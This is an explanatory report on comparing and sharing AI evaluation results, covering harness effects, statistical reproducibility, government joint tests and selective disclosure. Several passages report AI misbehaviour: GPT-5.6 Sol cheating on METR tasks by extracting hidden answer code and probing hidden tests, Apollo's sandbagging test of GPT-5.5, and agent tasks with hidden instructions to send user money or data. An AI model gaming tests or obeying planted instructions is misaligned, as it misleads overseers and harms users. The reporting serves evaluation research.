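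Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from automating AI research because it could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used AI research as its early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk was very low in those fields too.

Anthropic's ordinary tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set for ruling out that level. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold.

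#### What METR saw and disputed

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on more than the public report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR also had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. But it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it still depended on Anthropic's account of them.

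The survey questions showed, as the published summary had not, that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A researcher who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, because its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of similar surveys. It was less concerned about the small sample and the leading wording, such as one table's reference to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

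Five participants had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It did not contact those whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but warned that people may be less willing to report a high risk in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though the report had counted that person as a no. So after the follow-up, 15 participants had put the chance below 50% and one had given no usable answer.

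METR's other main objections concerned the reasoning. One was that ruling out full automation is not enough, because an AI system that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI research enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument that automation would show up in AI research before other dangerous fields.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. The review supports the first premise better than the 2025 exchange did, because METR identified particular errors in a published safety argument.

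#### How Anthropic responded

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April. It then wrote two versions of the review, one on the report as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. These were to correct the statement about the missing answer and to add the word "modest", which the report had left out when describing the survey's question about improvements to the software around the model. The other criticisms remained in both versions. METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers.

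METR's point about partial automation became more pressing in August, when Anthropic said AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### When evaluators disagree

Reviews like METR's may confuse people. A minister who hears from Anthropic that a risk is very low, and from METR that Anthropic's report does not adequately support this, may decide that nobody knows, or pick the more convenient verdict. A hasty reader could also take METR's criticism to mean that the model is dangerous, which METR did not claim.

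The worked example suggests that a second result is useful even when it disagrees with the first. If the first test doesn't detect the dangerous trait and the second does, the probability that the model has it is about 16%, up from 10% before any testing. A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one here because false alarms are rare. Partial copying doesn't change the 16% figure, since a second result that differs from the first can't be a copy of it.

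A reader who is unsure how to act on 16% can learn much more by finding out why the tests disagreed. If the alarm came from a grader's mistake, the reader can discard it, and the probability returns to 2.4%. If the first test cleared the model only because its harness was broken, the alarm is the only valid result, and the probability is 47%.

METR and Anthropic made it possible to trace these disagreements to their causes. METR rated how serious each disagreement was and explained its basis. Readers can therefore see that the missing answer was a reporting error, and that the survey's answer options made its results weak evidence even when reported correctly. The objection is stronger when readers cannot find the cause, as when Anthropic's two auditing agents disagreed in 2025 about o3's resistance to misuse.

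## When results from different evaluators can be compared

LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, has been scored at both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) reports that the gap came from different harnesses. Whether LLaMA looked better or worse than a rival with a score of 55 would depend on which figure a reader had seen.

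The argument for sharing depends on readers being able to compare results from different parties, which they can't do in a case like this. Two tests can also differ in many ways besides the harness.

### Where the differences come from

The evaluators may not have tested quite the same model. Providers, the companies that run a model for customers, sometimes compress it to save memory, or limit how much text it can take in. NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different abilities depending on the provider. Answers from a single provider also vary from run to run, even when the evaluator sets the temperature (the setting for randomness) to zero. The variation at zero comes partly from how providers batch requests.

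The tasks can differ without anyone noticing. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 published tests on three models and compared the scores answer by answer. One test asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The rerun followed the published procedure but drew entirely different listings, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. In another test, the published answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, but in the rerun Pythia gave real answers and got a few right.

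Elicitation and budget also affect results, by amounts that depend on the model. A token limit that a weak model never reaches may stop a stronger one halfway through a task. Two graders may also mark the same answer differently.

Evaluators who agree on everything the model did can still report different numbers if they use different scoring rules. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The evaluator adds up the prediction errors over the whole text, divides by the text's length and takes the exponential of the result. Some evaluators measure length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues report that two older models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, have perplexities of 10.9 and 5.5 by tokens, and 12.3 and 8.8 by words. Llama's perplexity is therefore about half of OPT's by tokens but only 28% lower by words.

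### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher when they need fewer actions relative to a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

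The Standard harness gives every company's models the same bare interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and uses compaction, summarising a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
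|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort levels, max and high. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 at low. Astra's score depends heavily on effort with the Standard harness but barely changes with the Provider Adapter, where it is already close to the maximum score. So no fixed correction converts one harness's scores into the other's, even for a single model.

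Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison too, and points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far ahead but about 8 times Sol's score instead of 13 times.

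OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment on the benchmark's public games, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. OpenAI trains its models this way and runs them this way in its products, so the Standard harness is unfamiliar to them. (Anthropic's Claude-built harness of 2025 had also lost the reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns.) OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show that the effect is real.

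The same post also includes two claims about human performance that can both be right. ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The first claim is about whether people can solve the games at all, and the score also depends on how many actions they needed.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores for each model because it thinks they serve different purposes. The Standard score is for comparing models under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter score shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

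### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule made an even larger difference when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests checked.

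METR usually counts cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it can do it, so counting the attempt as a success seems wrong, and counting it as a failure may underestimate the model. Leaving such attempts out avoids both assumptions, but in this case it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

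If one evaluator had published only the 11.3-hour figure and another only the figure above 270 hours, readers would have seen a more than twentyfold disagreement between two parties who agreed about everything the model had done. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two evaluators who both count cheating as failure could still get different results if their harnesses use different wording.

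### How much of a gap is chance

Evaluators usually report the margin of error that comes from the choice of questions. This margin can be far too small for comparing results from two evaluators.

As an invented example, one evaluator draws 200 questions from a large pool and finds that model A answers 70% of them correctly. A second evaluator draws another 200 and finds that model B answers 76% correctly. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a reader can divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that the luck of the draw would typically produce between two equally good models. The result is called z:

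z = 0.06 / √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 200) = 0.06 / 0.044 ≈ 1.35

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 18% of the time. By convention, researchers want this figure below 5%, which requires a z of at least 1.96.

So far the calculation assumes that the two evaluators test in exactly the same way. Now suppose that each evaluator's harness pushes its scores up or down by an unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two harnesses add 0.05² each to the variance (the square of the standard error):

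z = 0.06 / √(0.00196 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.06 / 0.083 ≈ 0.72

Adding more questions barely helps. If each evaluator uses 10,000 questions, a reader who considers only the sampling error from the choice of questions will calculate a z of 9.6 and feel certain that B is better. Including the uncertainty from the harnesses reduces z to 0.85. More questions can't raise it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the harnesses.

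The 5-point figure is an assumption, and it is too low for some tests. LLaMA's two scores differed by 15 points, and Astra's differed by at least 35 points at every level of effort.

Averaging results from several evaluators with unrelated harnesses would help, but it would take six evaluators per model to get z above 1.96. Having one evaluator test both models takes less work. If its harness adds 4 points to every score, the gap between the models stays the same.

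Using the same harness makes two models' scores comparable only if the harness helps both models equally. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce scientific results, Batzner and colleagues compared two harnesses on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Switching from one harness to the other made one version substantially more accurate and the other version less accurate. If switching harnesses can have opposite effects on two models from the same company, it seems risky to assume that a harness helps competitors' models equally.

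It also helps if both models answer the same questions and the evaluators publish item-level results. In the example, A would have got 140 of 200 questions right and B 152. Suppose B solved everything A solved and 12 more. If we count only the questions that one model solved and the other missed, z is about 3.5, which is strong evidence that B did better on this test. If instead B solved 36 questions that A missed, and A solved 24 that B missed, z is only about 1.5.

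In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same evaluator repeats a test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different evaluators run it. In the example, model A's score would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points if the first evaluator kept drawing new sets of 200 questions, and about 6 points if a different evaluator ran each test.

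An evaluator can estimate repeatability on its own by running the test again. Estimating reproducibility requires several evaluators to test the same model, as laboratories test identical samples in proficiency tests.

### Joint tests by government institutes

NAAIMES, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held joint tests of this kind in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The institutes were more interested in the methods than in the models, whose names they withheld in the third exercise. They concluded from the first two exercises that small changes in method can greatly affect the results.

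The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

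The third exercise was about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It had one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking.

#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore led the first part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists 158 English tasks. Kenya's institute wrote 10 of them, and other institutes translated the tasks into eight languages. In some tasks, the user directly asks for something criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request is harmless, but a file the agent has to read contains hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. A third group tests for leaks, using harmless requests that are easy to handle badly. For example, the agent has to post tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password.

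Two AI models acted as agents, two others graded their actions, and human annotators checked the grades. One grader disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages, the AI graders were more lenient than the humans.

Readers can't work out from the disagreement rate how wrong the average is. Suppose humans pass 40 of 100 runs, and the grader disagrees with them on 23. If the grader is too lenient on all 23, it passes 63. If it is too lenient on 12 and too strict on 11, it passes 41, so the average is almost right even though nearly a quarter of the verdicts are wrong.

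The scoring rules were also hard to get right. An agent that refused every task passed the criminal ones but failed the harmless ones. In the third group, an agent that couldn't operate the tools failed even though it had done no harm. The larger model's pass rate reached about 57% in its best language, compared with about 35% for the smaller one, but some of that gap may reflect skill with tools rather than caution. The institutes concluded that annotators should record more than pass or fail, so that readers can tell a lack of ability from a lack of safety.

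Even the network's own exercises are hard to compare with each other. The highest pass rates were about 99% in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, but only 60 to 70% with agents. UK AISI thinks this may mean that agents are harder to make safe, but warns that the exercises also used different models, topics and amounts of data.

#### Hacking

The UK led the second part and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They used two open models, E and F, and two public sets of hacking tasks. To make sure their set-ups were consistent, they first ran a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed some of the settings to see what difference that made.

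Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose, while model E hardly changed. An evaluator who picked a high temperature would have underestimated F compared with E. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, unlike the much larger increase in UK AISI's own later test. F stopped early, and E continued but made little use of the extra tokens. UK AISI suggests first testing different limits on a comparable model, then setting the limit where more tokens no longer help.

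The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores. Because the institutes tested only two models and a few variations, these findings are best taken as advice on what to check.

#### What the exercises measured

The institutes divided the work, partly because their staff knew different languages. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while others mostly translated, annotated or wrote tasks. In the fraud part, Singapore ran the main tests, and France and South Korea ran variations with other models, temperatures and grading instructions. This was a sensible use of limited staff, but it meant that most institutes had no scores of their own to compare with Singapore's. The shared baselines in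 the hacking part come closer to a test of reproducibility.

Adan and colleagues still counted only three published exercises in November 2026, so there seems to have been no new round that year. The network has written guidance instead, and published its first document on best practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI says the members will next work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

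NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same graders and scoring criteria when they compare models. How closely the prompts and settings should match depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should give every model the same prompt if they want to know how well that prompt works, but find a prompt that suits each model if they want to know what it is capable of.

NAAIMES also advises evaluators to compare their first results with published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This can reveal a broken set-up before the main run. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until it matches the developer's score no longer has an independent result.

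### Common formats for results

A reader can only judge whether two scores are comparable if the evaluators have recorded how they tested. Every Eval Ever, the community repository for results, uses a common format with five parts. The first records who ran the test and whether that was the developer or an outsider. The second identifies the model and the service or software it ran on. The third lists settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. The fourth contains the scores, the margin of error and a note on whether higher is better. The fifth, which is optional, contains the results for each test item. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know, and the record shows that it is missing.

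Converters translate the logs of three popular testing programs, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, into the common format, so evaluators don't have to fill all this in by hand. Another program then checks that the required fields are there and contain the right kind of data. It can reject a temperature entered as a word, but it can't detect whether an evaluator who recorded 0.7 really used that setting. If two parties disagree about a score, the repository keeps both records.

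By May 2026, contributors had added more than 200,000 results to the repository, originally in 31 formats and covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Most of the results lack important context. In 98% of cases, the record doesn't show which service ran the model. Temperature and maximum length are each known for only 23% of results, averaged over the 31 formats.

Discrepancies are much easier to investigate when item-level results are in a common format. Batzner and colleagues used the format for their reruns, which is how they spotted the blank answers and the different product listings. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and they attributed the rest to randomness in the models' answers. They acknowledge that the format can reveal a discrepancy but not always its cause, for instance if nobody recorded how the provider ran the model.

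#### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, the tool by Reuel and colleagues that draws on this repository, adds four signals to help readers interpret a result:

- Reproducibility: does the record include the basic settings that someone would need to rerun the test?
- Completeness: how much of the standard description of the benchmark is there, including its purpose and known limits?
- Provenance: who reported the result, the developer or an outsider?
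- Comparability: do scores for the same model on the same measure differ by more than 5%, and if so, which settings differ?

The first signal raises a warning for 96.5% of results. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

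Organisations that report the same measure for the same model often get different scores. The researchers found 181 groups of such results, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all pairs of a model and a benchmark that several parties had reported, only 7.2% showed such a difference, probably because for many of those pairs the parties had no measure in common. Results from several parties are so rare that neither figure is a good guide to evaluations in general.

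The 5% threshold is also crude because it doesn't account for the number of questions. If a model's true success rate is 70% and two evaluators test it in the same way with 200 questions each, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 questions each, this would almost never happen by chance. Comparing the difference with its standard error would be better, but Batzner and colleagues found that even the number of questions is often missing.

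#### OpenAI's playbook

In May 2026, OpenAI published a playbook recommending that outside evaluators first decide what kind of claim they want to make. To show what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could plausibly have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use a common harness or a few chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should attack them as hard as the kind of attacker they have in mind would.

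The report should then state the claim, describe the tasks, and specify the exact system, including its tools and safeguards. It should also give the budget, explain how the evaluator elicited the model's abilities, and describe the checks for anything that could distort the score, such as cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, answers the model had already seen, and deliberate underperformance.

OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If an attack works in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $200, a criminal would spend only about $4,000 on average for one success, so the success rate alone could understate the threat.

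Some of these disclosures make a result harder to interpret. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that high scores could block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, which makes the correct answers less reassuring.

#### What a format cannot fix

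A complete record still doesn't show whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. If two evaluators run the program-repair test from the first section in exactly the same way and both get 83%, they have shown that the result is reproducible, but not that the model could maintain a large piece of software, because the test only contains short programs with a single fault.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to define the ability they want to measure and explain why their tasks are a good test of it. A form can include a field for this explanation, but a subject expert has to judge whether it is convincing. NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure abilities that are easy to grade instead of those they care about. ARC Prize, for example, does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, even though Astra scored 99.9%. The games Astra was tested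 on have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Should everyone use the same harness?

If all evaluators used one harness, a major source of differences would disappear. METR's time horizons show how useful this can be. METR keeps its tasks, scoring method and a small number of harnesses the same for all the models it compares. When it expanded its tasks and changed its software in January 2026, it retested models on the new set-up so that readers would not mistake the change in method for progress.

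The main objection to a fixed harness is that it may underestimate some models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness used compaction, so a harness without it would have made the model look less dangerous than it was. Criminals can build their own harness, as the UK institute's experts did in one test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Their harness repeated a successful trick throughout a long conversation. When the question is how much harm a model could do, finding out what it can do at its best matters more than a fair comparison.

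A neutral harness is also hard to find. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for everyone, but it suits models that keep good notes and handicaps those that rely on their earlier reasoning. OpenAI proposes its own Codex CLI as one option for comparing models on coding tasks. The program is open source, but a competitor might still object that OpenAI develops its models with Codex in mind.

If an important comparison always used the same harness, developers would also have a reason to train their models for it, and scores could rise without any improvement elsewhere. NAAIMES notes that a model may score higher if its training included the format of a test, even if it has never seen the questions. If each developer supplies its own harness instead, a high score may partly reflect how much work went into the software around the model.

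Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize does, seems the most informative approach. If one model does better than another both on the common harness and with each developer's own, it is probably better at the task. If the order changes, the ranking depends on the harness. Running both is expensive, though. The twelve Astra runs in the table above cost about $359,000 in total. An evaluator who can afford only one harness can follow the French institute's advice for evaluators with limited resources, which is to work out first which decision the test should inform and which results would change it. A company choosing between two models needs to compare them under the conditions in which it would use them, whereas a government worried about misuse needs to test with the strongest set-up it can build.

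## Why parties share results and why they withhold them

Even comparable results mislead readers if the parties publish only the good ones. The argument for sharing therefore depends on its third premise, that the parties report everything relevant and keep taking part. Both parts of this premise are open to doubt because a developer often gains by withholding a bad result.

### Why silence can count as bad news

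In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an economic argument that withholding information should not work. Economists call the process it describes unravelling.

Suppose that every developer runs the same safety test and that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer can keep its score secret but cannot lie about it, and customers know that every developer has a score. If all developers stay silent, customers can only assume that each has the average score, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, customers know that the silent ones all scored below 0.5 and lower their estimate to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 0.125, and so on until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain from publishing.

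The argument that developers will disclose their results without being forced to assumes that publishing is free. If publishing costs a developer as much as 0.05 points of score would be worth, the lowest-scoring 10% of developers stay silent. The argument also assumes that customers notice a missing result and draw the right conclusion from it. Most importantly, it assumes that customers know the result exists, which often fails in AI testing because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run.

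### When readers don't know whether there was a test

If outsiders take silence as a sign of a bad result, all but the worst performers have a reason to disclose, which is called unravelling. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if silence could have an innocent explanation. A developer with a bad score can then withhold it, because outsiders can't tell that developer from one that has no score.

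In the example, suppose that each developer has a result with probability p. Customers know p, but can't tell whether a particular silent developer has a result. Developers who score below some cut-off t withhold, and those above it publish. At the cut-off, a developer does equally well either way, so t must equal the score that customers expect of a silent developer. A fraction 1 − p of all developers have no result, and would score 0.5 on average. Another fraction, pt, are hiding a result, and their average is t/2. Therefore:

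t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Solving for t gives:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If half of the developers have a result, the disclosure threshold t is 0.41, so developers withhold the worst 41% of results. Of 1,000 developers, 500 have no result, 207 withhold one and 293 publish. Outsiders can't tell the first two groups apart, so they assume a score of 0.41 for both. This overrates a developer who scored 0.1 and underrates the 500 with no result, who would have averaged 0.5.

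If 90% of developers have a result, the worst 24% of results stay hidden, and even if 99% have one, the worst 9% stay hidden. A little doubt about whether a test took place lets developers withhold the results that matter most for safety.

Unravelling probably works best for popular benchmarks, because customers expect every developer to run them and will notice a missing score. It probably works worst for unusual tests, such as tests for sabotage, because few customers know that a developer has run one.

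### A register of tests

A public register of tests could remove this doubt. Before each test, the evaluator would enter the model, the test and the date the result was due. Customers could then tell which silent developers had results. They would expect the average score from a developer without an entry, because it would have no result. A developer with an entry would have a result once the test was over, so p would be 1. The formula would then give a cut-off of 0, and unravelling would start again.

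A register of tests works only if developers enter each test before they know the result. A developer that could test in secret first would register only the tests with good scores. Developers might also respond to a register by testing less, because a test they don't run can't produce a bad result. In the example, a developer that doesn't know its score expects customers to estimate it at 0.5 on average whether or not it tests, so even a small cost would deter it from testing. A register would therefore work better alongside a duty to run certain tests.

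Developers might object that an entry in the register reveals an unreleased model to competitors. The register could keep entries sealed until the model is released, or use a cryptographic commitment, which hides a record's contents but makes any later change detectable.

It is less clear who would enforce a register. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that weren't registered in advance. Leaderboard operators and outside evaluators could do something similar in AI, since they know which tests they have begun, but they can't see the tests a developer runs in-house.

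A government could require developers to open those records, but in the United States the existing tools are weak. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that the White House pledge of September 2026 has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that falsely claimed to have registered all its tests might face a deceptive-practices case.

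California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they manage catastrophic risks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A developer that promised in its framework to register every test could therefore be fined for breaking that promise. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer could also avoid the risk of a fine by leaving the promise out of its framework.

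### Picking the best of many runs

Withholding also distorts the results that do appear. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70%, and luck in the choice of questions moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer runs the test ten times with fresh questions and publishes only the best score. On average, the highest of ten normally distributed scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

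1.54 × 3 ≈ 4.6 points

The developer will therefore report about 74.6%, although the model has not improved. The expected gain is 1.7 points with two runs, 5.6 with 20, and 6.7 with 50, so the first few extra runs cause most of the inflation. Readers could subtract the expected gain if they knew the number of runs, but someone who sees a single score has no reason to adjust it.

Developers usually test several versions of a model instead of rerunning one, and some of the differences between versions are real. If the true abilities of ten versions and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 4.2. The best score will be about 6.5 points above the average. Half of that lead will be a real improvement, and the other half will disappear when someone retests the chosen version.

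#### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard based on votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. From these votes, the operator estimates each model's skill with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

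In April 2025, the operator criticised Meta for not making it clear enough that its Llama 4 entry was a customised version, optimised for human preference. In the same statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operator promised to update its policies. That month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how many versions some companies had tested before release.

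"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, combined several data sources covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Between January and March 2025, it found 27 unreleased versions from Meta, all tested before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. The study found none from academic groups. A company could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one it preferred. This breaks an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, which computes the rankings, that the votes are an unbiased sample.

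It is harder to say how much companies gained. In a summary of their simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. These figures conflict, because testing more versions should bring a larger gain. In its published reply, Arena fairly objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary. To gain 100 points from ten versions, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65.

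The researchers also submitted the same model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical models overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise.

A developer who picks the best score takes advantage of ordinary noise. The two scores each had a margin of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the best score among ten identical models would be about 17 points above their true score on average. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink towards zero as new votes come in. A lead of 11 points means winning only about 52% of direct comparisons, but it can move a model up several places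 on a crowded leaderboard.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew they could test many versions. Arena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could do the same if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response on social media did not address the problem of choosing among unpublished scores.

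Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it had promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The policy it published in September 2025, when it was called LMArena, went further. The score of any model tested before release now stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This should remove most of the gain from luck, because the developer can't select the later votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, by April 2026 a developer that wanted a leaderboard score before release also had to confirm in writing that it would release the same model.

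The newer policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several unreleased versions, withdraw one partway through and receive the results privately, and those scores remain unpublished. But nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and limit private versions, for instance to three at a time. Arena would be well placed to keep a register of tests, since every test takes place on its platform.

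A developer also learns from the tests it doesn't publish. Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. Singh and colleagues found that they could collect 5.9% of the prompts with one version and 19.4% with three. A company that submits many versions therefore gets more training data and more chances at a lucky score.

### Why a developer would keep sharing

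The discussion so far has assumed that each developer decides about one result at a time. Two developers that expect to exchange results for years have another reason to share, because one that withholds results now may receive none later. Game theorists study this as a repeated game.

Suppose that in each round, a developer that shares its results loses c and gives the other developer a benefit b, which is larger than c. If there is only one round, each developer does better by withholding, whatever the other does, because it avoids losing c. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained b − c if both had shared.

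Now suppose there is always a chance of another round, and each developer stops sharing for good if the other withholds. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. If both keep sharing, each gets b − c now, δ times as much in the next round, δ² times as much in the one after that, and so on. The total is (b − c)/(1 − δ). A developer that withholds gets b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if:

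(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b

If c is 2 and b is 5, δ must be at least 0.4. The weight δ depends on how patient the developer is and how likely it thinks another round is. If it thinks the chance of another round is only 30%, δ can't be above 0.3, which is too low to sustain sharing.

In practice, a developer loses more by sharing a bad result than a good one. Suppose it loses 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 6 in the other. The average loss is 2.4, so with a benefit of 5 per round, an average future round is worth 2.6. A developer with a bad result will share it only if δ × 2.6/(1 − δ) is at least 6, which means a discount factor δ of about 0.7 or more. With a δ of 0.6, it would share its good results and stop at the first bad one.

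The rule also holds only if each developer notices when the other withholds, which is often impossible when nobody outside a developer knows which tests it ran. Suppose again that c is 2 and b is 5, but a developer can leave out costly results and its partner discovers this in only one round out of five. The required δ rises from 0.4 to about 0.77. A register would help with this too, because each developer could see what the other had tested.

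#### What makes sharing costly

Rankings discourage sharing because a result that helps the public choose between models hurts the developer whose model comes second. A company about to sell shares on the stock market has even more to lose, since investors will read the result too. Once a company is listed, however, securities law may require it to disclose serious problems.

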